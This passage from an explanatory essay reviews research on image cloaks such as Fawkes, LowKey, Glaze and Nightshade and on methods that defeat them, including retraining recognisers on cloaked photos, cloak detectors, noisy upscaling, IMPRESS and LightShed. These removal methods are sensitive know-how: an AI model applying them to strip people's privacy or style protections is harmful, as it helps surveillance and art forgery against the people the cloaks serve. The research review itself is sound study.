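A protector lacks all three, but missing feedback alone would harm her less than irrevocability does, because it mainly affects the pictures she has not posted yet. If she doesn't know that a cloak has been broken, she keeps applying it to new work. Tool makers have the same problem because, as Wenger and colleagues note, they cannot see whether or how commercial recognition systems are adapting. In research on repeated security games, the defender usually gets some feedback. The studies reviewed in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) cover defenders with full or partial feedback, whereas the illustrator in the opening example gets none unless an imitation of her work happens to turn up.

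Unequal resources affect how many methods the adversary can try, and how soon. Wenger and colleagues cite a value of $3.86 billion for the face-recognition market in 2020, which no volunteer project can match. But money matters less than one might expect, because the waiting adversary gets better models from other people's research, usually without paying for it, and the forgers Hönig and colleagues had in mind needed only free tools. A richer protector could test her cloak against more countermeasures before release, but not against models that didn't exist yet.

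### Secret randomness for each user

An adaptive adversary learns from the public tool, so one remedy would be to make what he learns useless against anyone else. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a cloak might use secret randomness for each user. The program would generate a private key on the illustrator's computer, and the key would determine the kind of pattern it adds. The adversary could still run the program on his own pictures and train a model to resist the result, but he would be learning about his own key. In the table, the illustrator would be drawing from a very large number of rows that he cannot tell apart.

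According to the same footnote, existing cloaks did not achieve this, and designing one that did was an open problem. *Hiding Visual Information via Obfuscating Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) offers a partial precedent. Its method visibly obscures a face image, and the owner can recover the original with a private "key model". Key models that differed only in their random starting values could not recover each other's images. A remover trained on pairs of protected and original images from one key also failed on images protected with another.

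An invisible cloak can vary much less. All its variants must fit within a small perturbation budget, go unnoticed by people and still mislead the same few image models, so they may well have a lot in common. An adversary could also run the tool under thousands of keys and train on all the results together.

Even a perfect version of this defense would not protect users against an oblivious adversary, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues acknowledge. This adversary waits for a model that small changes of this general kind do not mislead, and such a model would defeat every user's key at once.

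### How much the argument proves

The inequality shows that moving first is never better than moving second when one side's gain is the other's loss, but it doesn't show how large the disadvantage is. If the protector had a third cloak that worked 85% of the time against both methods, she could announce it in advance and lose almost nothing. Some first moves do hold up in this way. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues go further and claim that cloaks can never protect people from face recognition, and Hönig and colleagues call the limitations of style cloaks "inherent". Both claims need a further, empirical premise that later or better-chosen models will resist today's perturbations.

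Some cloaks would have failed even if the protector had moved second. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (2026) tested a protector who knows the removal method in advance. The experimenters ran their own denoiser after every optimisation step of UnGANable, a cloak against face manipulation, so that each step could correct for the damage. On 17 images whose protection they had already removed once, the improved cloak did little better. They tried the same with SIREN, which marks pictures so that their owner can later detect unauthorised training on them, and the detection rate still fell from 99% to zero. In the table, this corresponds to a removal method against which every available cloak has a low number. The protector then does badly whether she moves first or second, because small perturbations are weak.

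Another objection is that committing first is sometimes an advantage. Economists study this in Stackelberg games, where a leader commits to a course of action and a follower responds after seeing it. In Conitzer's example, the first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's.

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
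| Leader plays Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both choose at the same time, the leader plays Up, which gives her more whatever the follower does. He expects this and plays Left, so each gets 1. If she can commit to Down, he prefers Right, and she gets 2. She does even better by committing to play Up with 49% probability and Down with 51%. He still prefers Right, and she averages 2.49.

Police forces use this idea. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes software that randomises checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport and assigns armed marshals to American flights. An attacker who watches for weeks may learn how likely a patrol is at each place, but not where tomorrow's patrol will be.

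Commitment helps the leader in Conitzer's example because the two players' interests partly coincide, so her promise changes what the follower wants to do in a way that benefits her. An illustrator and a forger who wants her style share no such interest. When interests are strictly opposed, a protector who randomizes optimally and keeps the outcome secret does equally well whether or not she announces the odds. Announcing a single choice can only hurt her, as it does in rock-paper-scissors.

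Nightshade is a more promising case. A company training a general-purpose model wants good pictures but doesn't want to damage its product, so a credible threat of poisoned data might lead it to leave an artist's work alone, which would suit her too. But *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) proves that in most games without strictly opposed interests, the leader's ideal commitment loses its value if the follower is even slightly unsure what it is. In Conitzer's example, a follower who misjudges the 49% as 51% switches to Left, and the leader's average drops from 2.49 to 0.49. She can leave room for error by promising Down 60% of the time, which still gives her an average of 2.4. An artist relying on deterrence has no such control over what a scraper believes about the pictures he is collecting, and if he expects to filter out or clean the poisoned ones, the threat gives him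 little reason to stay away.

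## Face cloaks against later and adapted recognition models

How much an adversary gains by moving second depends on the cloaks and models involved. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues measured this for three face cloaks: the original Fawkes (version 0.3, July 2020), its major update (version 1.0, April 2021) and LowKey. They used FaceScrub, a collection of more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. In each trial, one celebrity was the protector. The adversary's gallery held 70% of each celebrity's photos, and the protector's photos in it were all cloaked at the tool's strongest setting. The researchers then tested the recognition system on the protector's remaining photos, which were not cloaked. For each photo, the system returned only the closest gallery match. They averaged the error rates over 20 trials with different protectors.

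With an ordinary feature extractor called WebFace, the system misidentified 55–77% of new photos of a person who used cloaks, depending on the cloaking tool, compared with 8% for people who had not cloaked any photos. It still identified the cloak user correctly in 23–45% of her new photos.

This design favours the adversary by using photos from a curated collection and having only one person at a time use a cloak. In other ways it favours the protector. Only the top match counts, whereas police looking for a suspect might accept a list of 50 candidates. The photos were also already aligned and of a fixed size, so the cloaks did not have to survive unknown cropping and resizing. The main results were similar on PubFig, a second collection with over 11,000 photos of 150 celebrities.

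### Training on the tool's own output

An adaptive adversary can run the public tool on faces he already has. In the experiment, he had labelled photos of 265 celebrities, none of whom served as the protector. He cloaked all of their photos with Fawkes 0.3, and those of smaller groups with Fawkes 1.0 and LowKey. He then continued training the WebFace extractor on the originals and the cloaked copies, labelling both with the same person's name. To match both to that name, the extractor had to give them similar features, which meant relying on facial details that the cloaks leave intact. LightShed, a later program that strips cloaks from artworks, also learns from a public tool's output.

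The retrained extractor made all three cloaks useless. Its error rate for people who cloaked their photos was no higher than for the average person, even though it had not been trained on their faces or their cloaked photos. It also worked on the PubFig dataset without being trained on it.

The result also held when faces were matched with a simple classifier trained on top of a frozen extractor, one of the setups in the original Fawkes tests. The cloaks were stronger against this classifier, with Fawkes 1.0 and LowKey causing error rates of at least 93%, but retraining the extractor on cloaked photos brought these back to about the normal level.

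Ordinary adversarial training is much harder than training against face cloaks, because the model has to resist perturbations computed against itself. Whenever its weights change, the attacker can look for a new weakness, so the training has to keep generating new perturbations. Cloaks are already fixed, so the adversary can generate his training examples once, and his model needs to resist only the kind of perturbation the tool produces. Retraining took 500 steps of 32 photos each.

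In 2020, Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, suggested that his company could use Fawkes to improve its model's reading of altered pictures. Ben Zhao, one of the tool's makers, replied that adversarial training "does not work against a poisoning attack", according to the UChicago computer science department's news site. He argued that training on cloaked photos would corrupt the model because the company would not know which of a user's photos were cloaked. But the adversary in the experiment cloaks his training photos himself, so he knows which ones are cloaked. He doesn't need to sort the photos he has scraped, because the retrained extractor handles cloaked and uncloaked photos alike.

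The adversary can also sort cloaked photos from clean ones if he wants to. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a small image classifier on cloaked and clean photos of 25 people and tested it on photos of 20 others. At the tools' strongest settings, 99.8% of the photos it flagged were cloaked, and it found 99.8% of the cloaked photos. The cloaks evidently have something in common, although the Fawkes team had expected the variation between them to make them hard to detect. A detector trained only on Fawkes classified LowKey photos with 99.4% accuracy, though one trained on LowKey found only 44% of photos cloaked with Fawkes. Detection lets the adversary discard cloaked photos and keep any clean ones. It could also draw attention, for example from the police, to people who use cloaks.

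### Waiting for another model

An oblivious adversary switches to another extractor. Fawkes 0.3 failed against every extractor tested except WebFace, the surrogate it was built on. Fawkes 1.0 caused a 100% error rate on its own surrogate, Celeb1M, and worked against several other established extractors. It failed against MagFace, a face-recognition model from March 2021, and against a version of CLIP, OpenAI's general model that connects images with text. LowKey worked against all the dedicated face recognisers, including MagFace, but also failed against CLIP.

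The researchers knew of no face-recognition system built on CLIP, so they built one. The original CLIP recognised 83% of clean FaceScrub photos and identified LowKey users correctly 71% of the time. Fine-tuning it on faces raised its accuracy above 95% but removed most of its resistance to cloaks. A weighted average of the two models' weights recognised 92% of clean photos. LowKey doubled this model's error rate, but it still identified LowKey users correctly 84% of the time.

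These results are weaker evidence than they seem that waiting for newer models helps the adversary. MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP in the same month as LowKey, so the adversary hardly had to wait. LowKey also withstood MagFace, which came out two months after it. The face tests mainly show that the cloaks did not protect against all the models already available.

The evidence that protection fades over the years comes from a test on ImageNet, a standard collection of photos for object recognition. The researchers computed perturbations of up to 16/255 on four models that were current in 2015, then tested newer models on the same photos. The table gives the share of photos that some of these newer models classified correctly on the first guess.

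| Model | Published | Original photos | Perturbed photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | December 2015 | 76% | 8% |
| Dual Path Network | July 2017 | 80% | 25% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2018 | 85% | 49% |
| SSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2019 | 82% | 26% |
| ViT-16 | October 2020 | 83% | 57% |

Newer models did not always resist the perturbations better than older ones, but the trend is bad for people who rely on cloaks, and an adversary can choose the best model available. The researchers describe the perturbations as nearly ineffective against later models, which is too strong, since they still lowered ViT-16's accuracy by 26 percentage points.

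A company might hesitate to switch to a more resistant model if it is less accurate for the majority who don't use cloaks. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that the company could run both models. The system runs MagFace first and uses the more resistant model only when MagFace finds no close match. This often happens with a cloaked person, because the features of her gallery photos are far from those of her real face. The researchers set the threshold for a close match so that fewer than 2% of clean photos went through both models. The combined system was at least as accurate as MagFace alone on clean photos and kept most of the second model's resistance to cloaks.

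### Photos without a working cloak

The researchers also tested a protector who had switched from Fawkes 0.3 to Fawkes 1.0. They cloaked half of her photos with each version and used Celeb1M as the extractor. Version 1.0 alone had produced a 100% error rate on this model, but the mixture produced 6%. The older cloak barely affects Celeb1M, so the extractor still recovered her real features from half of the gallery, and one close match is enough to identify her in a new photo.

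A single uncloaked photo, about 1.5% of an average person's gallery photos in FaceScrub, was also enough to defeat the protection. Protection had declined more gradually in the Fawkes team's own tests, where the adversary trained a classifier on all of a person's photos together. *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem* (Shan, 2025), a thesis by one of Fawkes's lead developers, reports that protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of those photos were uncloaked.

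The team proposed a second account as a remedy. It would appear to belong to somebody else, but cloaks would give its photos features close to the protector's real ones. A recognition model might then match a new photo of her to the other account's name. With the second account, protection stayed above 87% as long as fewer than 31% of the adversary's photos of her were uncloaked. Zhao also expected people's cloaked photos to outnumber their older ones over time.

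Neither idea works if the adversary builds the gallery only from photos posted before the first cloaking tools came out. Most people already have such photos online, so Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that even a perfect cloak would have come too late for them. A perfect cloak could still help someone with no earlier photos online, such as a child, provided nobody ever posts an uncloaked photo of them.

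### The Fawkes team's response

Microsoft's Azure had apparently stopped being fooled by Fawkes even before these experiments. It was one of the three commercial services against which the Fawkes team had reported complete protection in 2020. For *An exploration of the suitability of Fawkes for practical applications*, Janssen and Carton trained Azure in January 2021 on 70 cloaked photos of one of themselves, along with photos of 40 other people. Azure then correctly identified him in all 31 unaltered test photos, whichever cloaking level they had used on the training photos. The strongest cloak only reduced Azure's average confidence from 96.6% to 79.3%.

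According to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition*, the Fawkes team reported signs that Microsoft had trained Azure against the tool, and the team quickly issued a fix. It's hard to be sure of the cause from outside. The 2020 and 2021 tests each used one person's photos, and Fawkes 0.3 transferred poorly to other models anyway. In 2021, UChicago CS called the contest with Azure a "cat-and-mouse arms race", a description that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues reject. Emily Wenger, the other lead developer, defended such tools as a way to give people some power they didn't have before.

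Shan's thesis answers the retraining experiment more directly, although he gives the answer in defence of Glaze. He argues that retraining weakens a cloak without entirely removing its effect, and that the remaining effect is often too small to change the name a face recogniser returns but large enough to spoil a generated picture. He therefore largely concedes that retraining works against face cloaks.

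### Newer face cloaks

Later schemes have improved on Fawkes and LowKey in some respects, but they have not overturned the 2021 result. Many address a slightly different situation, in which the adversary has a named photo of someone and searches for her among pictures posted online. The cloak is meant to stop those pictures from matching the named photo. Some newer tools use image generators to add makeup instead of faint noise.

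*DivTrackee versus DynTracker* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested a searcher who adds each picture he finds of a person to his gallery and searches again until he finds no more. In a trial with one celebrity from the FaceScrub dataset and the MagFace recognition model, a single search from a clean photo found 34% of the pictures protected by a makeup tool called Clip2Protect, and repeated searching found 98%. The researchers attribute the increase to the way such tools steer all of a user's pictures towards the same other face. This makes the pictures resemble one another, so the first few the searcher finds lead him to the rest.

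Fawkes and LowKey did no better in an adapted version of the test, in which the searcher started with one cloaked photo and looked for clean ones. His success rate rose from 39% to 99% against Fawkes and from 9% to 99% against LowKey. This fits the earlier result, because the first clean photo he recognises gives him an uncloaked reference.

Fan and colleagues then built a cloak called DivTrackee, which steers each picture towards a different, randomly chosen face and makes it unlike the last ten pictures it protected. Repeated searching found 22–37% of the pictures DivTrackee protected in three collections of celebrity photos, and 43–52% in a fourth with higher resolution. The same tests found about 80% or more of the pictures protected by older makeup tools. This is an improvement, but the tests covered only five people per collection and mostly used ready-made recognisers that nobody had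 trained on DivTrackee's output. DivTrackee did worse against the commercial service Face++, which the researchers suspect had used adversarial training or something similar. Shan and colleagues had designed Fawkes against companies that track many people, not against somebody determined to find one person.

Even without repeated searches, cloaks transfer only partially to other recognition models. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) compares cloaks on six recognition models. AdvCloak, a recent cloak computed on a single surrogate model, kept the correct name out of first place 66% of the time on average, and out of the top five 55% of the time.

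Some of the high success rates reported for newer cloaks also come from unrealistic tests. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) examined 13 methods and found that most tests shrink the whole photo, or a rough box around the face, to the size the recogniser expects. Real systems locate the eyes, nose and mouth, align the face to a template and crop it. When the same protected photos were aligned and cropped this way, the success rate of a standard perturbation method fell from 55% to 24%, while that of the paper's own stronger method fell only from 93% to 86%.

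Most of this loss is avoidable. The software can include the alignment step when it computes the perturbation, as LowKey did in 2021. Including this step raised protection by 24 to 58 percentage points on a commercial system and on three modern recognisers that had not served as surrogates. A change of recogniser doesn't always undo a cloak. But these gains were measured against finished models, and Zhang and colleagues found in their 2026 survey that designers still test most protections against adversaries who adapt little or not at all.

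## Style cloaks against noise and upscaling

Shan expected style cloaks to survive where face cloaks failed, because even a weakened cloak can spoil a generated picture. In late 2023, *IMPRESS* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described the first method built to remove style cloaks. It was meant to purify cloaked art, or strip the perturbation and keep the picture.

IMPRESS exploits a side effect of the cloak. If someone passes an ordinary painting through Stable Diffusion without a prompt, it comes out looking almost the same. A cloaked Monet comes out visibly changed and closer to the cloak's target style, because the encoder has misread it. IMPRESS therefore looks for a picture that resembles the cloaked one but survives the round trip. With c for the cloaked picture, z for the purified one, and E and D for the encoder and decoder, it solves

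minimise over z: squared distance between z and D(E(z)), subject to LPIPS(z, c) < 0.1

The cloaked picture already looks like the original, so a purified picture that stays close to the cloaked one should also look like the original. The method leaves out the denoising steps between encoder and decoder because including them would make the optimisation much harder.

Cao and colleagues wrote their own version of Glaze from the published description and cloaked works by eight historical artists, including Monet and Cézanne. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 24 works by each artist, then used a CLIP-based classifier to pick the three most likely genres for each generated image. The artist's genre was among the three for 90.8% of images after training on clean art, 42.5% after training on cloaked art and 87.0% after training on purified art. They also tried to build a cloak that IMPRESS could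 not remove, by adding the round-trip condition to Glaze's own loss. Purification still brought the figure back to about 82% or more, whatever weight they gave the condition. The two aims probably conflict, because Glaze works by making the encoder encode the picture wrongly, and a wrongly encoded picture comes out of the round trip changed.

In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, the Glaze team (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) objected mainly to the choice of artists. Stable Diffusion can imitate Monet before any fine-tuning, so a good imitation of Monet is weak evidence that the model learned his style from the purified paintings. Glaze is meant for living artists, whose styles the model has barely learned. When the team ran the IMPRESS code on cloaked work by two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim Van Deun, the resulting imitations were full of artifacts. Results were similar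 for Ivan Aivazovsky and Ivan Shishkin, two historical painters whose work has smooth surfaces. The team also objected to the classifier, because it still labels a badly damaged cubist painting as cubist.

The Glaze team had used the same measure in its own paper, alongside ratings by artists, and dropped it in October 2023. By that measure, the original Glaze pushed 96% of imitations out of the right genre, while the copy that Cao and colleagues purified pushed out 57.5%, so they may have removed a weaker cloak than the real one. But the reply had no user study either and showed only sample images from a handful of artists.

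### A comparison with unprotected art

Hönig and colleagues used human judges to evaluate Glaze 1.1.1, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth on the work of ten artists. Five were historical, and five were contemporary artists from the portfolio site ArtStation, including two whose work the Glaze team had used in its own tests. The researchers cloaked 18 pictures by each artist, with Glaze at its highest setting and the other two tools at a budget of 8/255, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them. They then used each fine-tuned model to generate images from ten prompts, such as "a mountain" and "a shoe with a plant growing inside".

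The forger in this experiment has no clean work by the artist. As a baseline, he trains on the cloaked pictures as they are, which the paper calls naive mimicry. He can also use one of four countermeasures:

- Gaussian noising adds random noise to the cloaked pictures before training.
- DiffPure adds noise and then has a second image generator, here Stable Diffusion XL, remove it.
- Noisy upscaling adds noise and then runs an upscaler, a model that enlarges a picture and fills in detail.
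- IMPRESS++ extends IMPRESS. It also steers the fine-tuned model away from the look of the cloaked art and cleans up the images it generates.

IMPRESS++ needs access to the model's internals. The other three methods only change the training pictures, so they would work with any online service that fine-tunes a model on uploaded pictures. Noisy upscaling took under four minutes per picture on a workstation graphics card, or about an hour for an artist's 18 pictures.

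The judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In each comparison, they saw some of the artist's real work and two generated images for the same prompt. One image came from a model trained on cloaked art, and the other from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected art. Five annotators chose the image of higher quality and, separately, the one closer to the artist's style. For each artist and each question,

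success rate = votes for the image from cloaked art ÷ (10 prompts × 5 annotators)

A rate of 50% means the annotators could not tell the forger's images from imitations of unprotected art, while a rate near zero means the cloak worked very well.

The comparison distinguishes the cloak's effect from the generator's own shortcomings. In a separate check, annotators called imitations of unprotected art successful only a little over 70% of the time. If the researchers had asked only whether imitations of cloaked art succeeded, they would have credited the cloak with many failures it did not cause.

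### Why noise helped and compression did not

Glaze withstood noise, compression and upscaling in Shan and colleagues' own tests, but in those tests the mimic used the denoiser or upscaler only on the generated images, after the model had already trained on the cloaked pictures. Hönig and colleagues upscaled the cloaked pictures before training.

The order does not explain everything, because upscaling compressed pictures before training also gave poor results. The upscaler is a diffusion model trained on pictures with added random noise, and it takes the strength of that noise as an input. It removes noise of that strength and redraws what the noise has obscured, based on what it has learned about how pictures normally look. The forger adds enough noise to obscure the cloak, along with some of the drawing's fine detail. Shapes, colours and strong edges remain recognisable, so the upscaler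 can restore them. It is unlikely to restore the cloak, because pictures don't normally contain one.

JPEG compression leaves a different kind of damage, such as blocky patterns that depend on the picture. The upscaler has not learned to remove these patterns, so it magnifies them as if they were real detail. It also treats a cloak as real detail and largely preserves it if the forger upscales the cloaked picture without processing it first.

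Adding noise is not enough by itself to defeat a style cloak. A model can still detect the cloak's weak pattern by combining many noisy pixels, as in the earlier example of birds and ships, and it also learns to reproduce the noise. The upscaler removes both the pattern and the noise by redrawing the picture.

### What the annotators preferred

The table gives the average success rates over the ten artists, for quality first and then for style.

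| Forger's method | Anti-DreamBooth | Glaze | Mist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive mimicry | 12%, 22% | 22%, 31% | 9%, 19% |
| Gaussian noising | 21%, 31% | 30%, 35% | 21%, 35% |
| IMPRESS++ | 32%, 29% | 35%, 28% | 37%, 32% |
| DiffPure | 27%, 31% | 32%, 38% | 36%, 37% |
| Noisy upscaling | 45%, 44% | 39%, 42% | 43%, 44% |
| Best of the four countermeasures | 57%, 52% | 57%, 51% | 62%, 53% |

Glaze gave the weakest protection of the three tools against naive mimicry, in which the forger does nothing about the cloak. Hönig and colleagues found that naive mimicry succeeded about 30% of the time against Glaze, but the original Glaze study implies a rate of at most 10%. In that study, imitations of unprotected art failed about 4% of the time, and imitations of cloaked art succeeded about 6% of the time. An image from cloaked art should win a comparison with one from unprotected art only if it succeeds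 or the other fails, which has a chance of at most 6% + 4% = 10%.

The gap between 10% and 30% is only a rough measure because the two studies used different participants and questions. Hönig and colleagues attribute it mainly to the fine-tuning script. They used a standard script from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and noticed in early trials that Glaze did much worse than its makers had claimed. The Glaze team then sent them the script from its own tests, which fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the Glaze paper names version 2.1, and produced worse imitations even from unprotected art. In sample images from one artist, Glaze protected well against this script but much less well against the standard one, which was not designed to defeat cloaks.

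With noisy upscaling, the median artist's success rate was above 40% for each tool. Across all three tools, the method worked about as well on contemporary artists (43.5%) as on historical ones (42.2%), which answers the main objection to IMPRESS. For Glaze alone, the individual artists' results average 38% for the contemporary group and 43% for the historical one. With naive mimicry, those averages are 21% and 32%. Differences between groups of five artists could easily be due to chance, but these fit the Glaze team's view that it is harder to protect artists whose styles the generator has already learned.

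A forger can also try all four countermeasures and keep the best image for each prompt. When human evaluators made this choice, the forger's images won more than half of the votes against imitations of unprotected art. The forger had four attempts per prompt and the unprotected baseline had one, so this result doesn't mean that a cloak makes an artist easier to copy. Choosing the best image by a few votes also inflates its score by chance. If four images were as good as the baseline and five evaluators voted on each at random, the image with the most votes would still have 72% of them on average. The forger does gain from discarding whatever doesn't work, but the size of that gain is uncertain.

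Protection varied greatly between artists. After noisy upscaling, imitations of one contemporary artist's Glaze-protected work won 12% of the votes on quality and 30% on style, while another's won 54% and 58%. Hönig and colleagues found that the forger did worst with artists whom the generator imitated badly even from unprotected art. They also found that in many of the comparisons where all five annotators rejected the noisy-upscaling image, neither image matched the artist's style. An artist whom the generator already imitates badly appears well protected but gains little from the cloak. Artists could not learn from the tools how vulnerable they were, and a forger can choose the artists on whom his method works.

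The annotators were not artists because most artists the researchers approached were reluctant to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. In a pilot, the annotators' answers were barely better than chance. The researchers then added a training session and accepted answers only from people who got at least 80% of the control questions right.

Careless answers would bias the study against the cloaks, because random votes push every success rate towards 50%. The results limit the size of this bias. Naive mimicry of Mist-protected art won only 9% of the votes on quality, and random answers would favour the forger half the time, so at most 18% of those answers were random. If the same share of answers was random throughout the study, removing them would lower noisy upscaling's success rate against Mist only from 43% to 41%.

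This calculation doesn't cover differences that artists would notice but careful laypeople would miss. Hönig and colleagues reply that laypeople's opinions matter because laypeople may be the artist's customers. They add that a few artists acknowledged the methods had worked on their styles.

### Glaze 2.0, 2.1 and art already online

In a note on its website, the Glaze team accepted that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0, but argued that it also damages the image. The note compares the attack to firing many small pellets at a picture and having a model fill in the holes. The model's predictions replace the artist's own pixels along with the cloak, so a forger who removes more of the cloak also loses more of the style. By this account, art with flat colours and little texture is the most vulnerable. The team saw the worst damage in faces,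 textured art and high-contrast art. It first used its own version of the upscaling method, and later acknowledged that Hönig and colleagues' code produced better images. The team also disagreed with them about whether imperfect tools are worth releasing.

Hönig and colleagues had tested whether noisy upscaling loses detail. They ran it on twelve uncloaked originals, two by each of six artists, and asked annotators to compare the results with the untouched pictures. The annotators preferred the processed version 50% of the time for quality and 48.3% of the time for style. Twelve pictures are too few to rule out damage to particular styles, and artists might be better than laypeople at spotting it.

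Glaze 2.0 came out after the user study had ended. Its makers promised much better protection, especially for smooth art such as anime and cartoons. Hönig and colleagues tested it at its highest setting on pictures by Stas Voloshin, who draws in a cartoon style. The new cloak was more visible than the old one, but noisy upscaling still led to almost perfect imitations. A new version of Mist also left more visible marks and did no better. These tests used sample images from only one artist, in a style that the Glaze team considers especially vulnerable. That was still a fair choice for testing Glaze 2.0, because its makers had promised improvement on this kind of art.

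Hönig and colleagues had shared their findings before publication, and the Glaze team responded with version 2.1, which added what the team called "short term tweaks" against noisy upscaling. The team published sample results for detailed photographs, textured art and smoother art, and said it was planning a stronger update. These samples are much weaker evidence than the user study that version 1.1.1 failed. The Glaze project also warns that its tool does little or nothing for styles the generator has already learned, such as impressionism or popular kinds of anime. Other removal methods have since targeted version 2.1, including the one in *BridgePure* (2024).

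Copies a forger made before version 2.1 came out keep the old cloak. New cloaks might still protect an artist whose work is partly exposed, because Shan and colleagues found that artists rated the protection successful 87% of the time even when only a quarter of the forger's pictures were cloaked. But a forger who needs only 18 pictures can often leave out the newer ones.

### Predicting which artworks a cloak can protect

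The differences that Hönig and colleagues saw between artists also exist between individual artworks. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, measured them for 300 artworks, using six cloaking methods at nine budgets from 2/255 to 18/255. The methods did not include Glaze, but they did include *StyleGuard* (2025), which uses an upscaler when computing its cloak so that the cloak will survive noisy upscaling.

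Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on one artwork at a time and used automated measures to compare the generated images with it. For similarity of style, the score is

protection = (similarity after training on the original − similarity after training on the cloaked version) ÷ (similarity after training on the original − similarity before any training)

The score is 0 if the cloak makes no difference and 1 if the model imitates the artwork no better than it did before training. An artwork passes the lower of two thresholds if its score reaches the level at which human raters judged that about half of the generated images had lost the style or were too distorted to use.

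The same cloak protected some artworks far better than others. Two artworks with similar texture and equally visible changes scored 0.95 and 0.02 with the same method. Scores varied 1.6 to 1.9 times as much between artworks as between repeated training runs. An artwork that was hard to protect with one method also tended to be hard to protect with the others, so switching tools may not help its owner much.

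These results complicate both earlier explanations of why protection varies. The Glaze team suggested that texture helps, but Kang and colleagues found highly textured artworks harder to protect. Both may be right, because the Glaze team was describing protection after noisy upscaling, while Kang and colleagues compared artworks without purification. Hönig and colleagues pointed to artists whom the generator imitates badly even without protection. Kang's score accounts for this by dividing by how much the model learns from the original, but large differences remain.

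Noisy upscaling was still effective in these tests. Kang and colleagues tried it on 100 artworks with three of the methods, including StyleGuard, at the largest budget, 18/255. With the best method, 54% of artworks passed the lower threshold on one measure of style, 47% on another and 55% on a measure of image quality.

The perturbations that protected about half of the artworks were far stronger than those most artists use. Even at 6/255, the average visible change was 0.14 on the LPIPS scale, compared with a cap of 0.05 in Glaze's original tests. In the Glaze team's survey, only about a third of artists were willing to post work with changes of 0.2. An artwork can also count as protected even if roughly half of the generated images are usable, so a forger can generate many images and keep the good ones.

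Kang and colleagues also built PATINA, a tool that estimates how well a cloak will protect an artwork before the artist posts it. PATINA applies a short trial cloak, measures how existing models respond to the result, and recommends the weakest cloak that it predicts will be sufficient. This takes about 28% as much computation as one fine-tuning run and gives artists the check that Hönig and colleagues found missing.

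PATINA warns the artist when it predicts that every available cloak will fail. For noisy upscaling, it gave this warning for 40% to 57% of artworks, depending on the measure. On the first style measure, 33% of the artworks with a warning passed anyway at the largest budget, compared with 74% of those without one. About a quarter of the artworks without a warning failed, and their artists would have posted them wrongly believing they were protected. The prediction also assumes that the artist knows which purification the forger will use. Kang and colleagues leave open whether any cloak can reliably resist noisy upscaling, and whether their findings apply to newer generators such as Flux, which have a different architecture.

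## Trained removers and general-purpose image editors

The noise added in noisy upscaling covers part of the drawing along with the cloak, so the upscaler has to reconstruct what was underneath. Two later approaches reduce this problem. An adversary can train a network on a tool's output until it can estimate the perturbation and subtract it without changing the rest of the picture. Or he can use a general-purpose image editor that redraws the picture well enough that any errors don't matter, which he can do without knowing which tool the artist used.

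### Learning the perturbation from the tool

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, took the first approach. Their program works in four steps.

1. The adversary runs ordinary pictures through the tool. Each one gives him a clean picture x and a protected version x + δ, and the difference between them is the exact perturbation δ.
2. He trains an autoencoder on these pairs. An autoencoder is a network that squeezes its input into a compact form and then builds a picture from that. Engineers usually train one to rebuild its input, but this one has to output only δ, so it learns to discard whatever the picture shows.
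3. Given a new picture, the network returns an estimate of the perturbation, δ̂. The program measures the entropy of this estimate, meaning how varied its values are, and flags the picture as protected if the entropy exceeds a threshold.
4. The program subtracts δ̂ from the flagged picture.

For a clean picture, the estimate should be almost blank. If 99% of its pixels have one value and 1% have another, its entropy is 0.99 × log₂(1/0.99) + 0.01 × log₂(1/0.01), or about 0.08 bits. An estimate with values spread evenly over 16 levels has an entropy of 4 bits, so a threshold between 0.08 and 4 bits separates the two estimates.

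Subtracting the estimated perturbation leaves x + (δ − δ̂), the original picture plus the network's error. The Glaze team had objected that noisy upscaling replaces the artist's pixels with a model's predictions. That objection is weaker here because an accurate estimate leaves the artist's original pixels almost unchanged.

LightShed flagged 99.98% of the pictures protected with Nightshade and none of the clean ones. Foerster and colleagues also report that the method generalises across perturbation techniques, so a single network can recognise pictures protected by several tools. One network they shared with other researchers was trained on Nightshade, Glaze, Mist and MetaCloak.

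LightShed did less well when other researchers tested it. In the figures quoted earlier from *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, it flagged 93.8% of Nightshade pictures but only 50% of Glaze pictures. Glaze may leave a fainter trace. Inside LightShed's network, Nightshade pictures produced the strongest responses, which persisted from layer to layer, while the responses to Glaze pictures faded sooner. Applying Nightshade and then Glaze doesn't hide either of them, since the combination made the detectable pattern stronger. The analysis of the network's layers used only nine pictures, each in four versions.

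The LightShed project page offers the code by email request, for research only. A forger would have to build his own version, but he could follow the published steps. On the same page, Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, one of the program's makers, calls the work a chance to "co-evolve defenses".

### What filtering does to Nightshade

Detection is a bigger problem for Nightshade than for Glaze, because a company that trains a general-purpose model can do without some of its pictures. The Nightshade team tested several filters before release. One, which discards pictures with unusually high training error, removed 47% of the poisoned pictures and 10% of the clean ones. Out of 300 poisoned pictures, 159 got through, more than enough for the attack to work.

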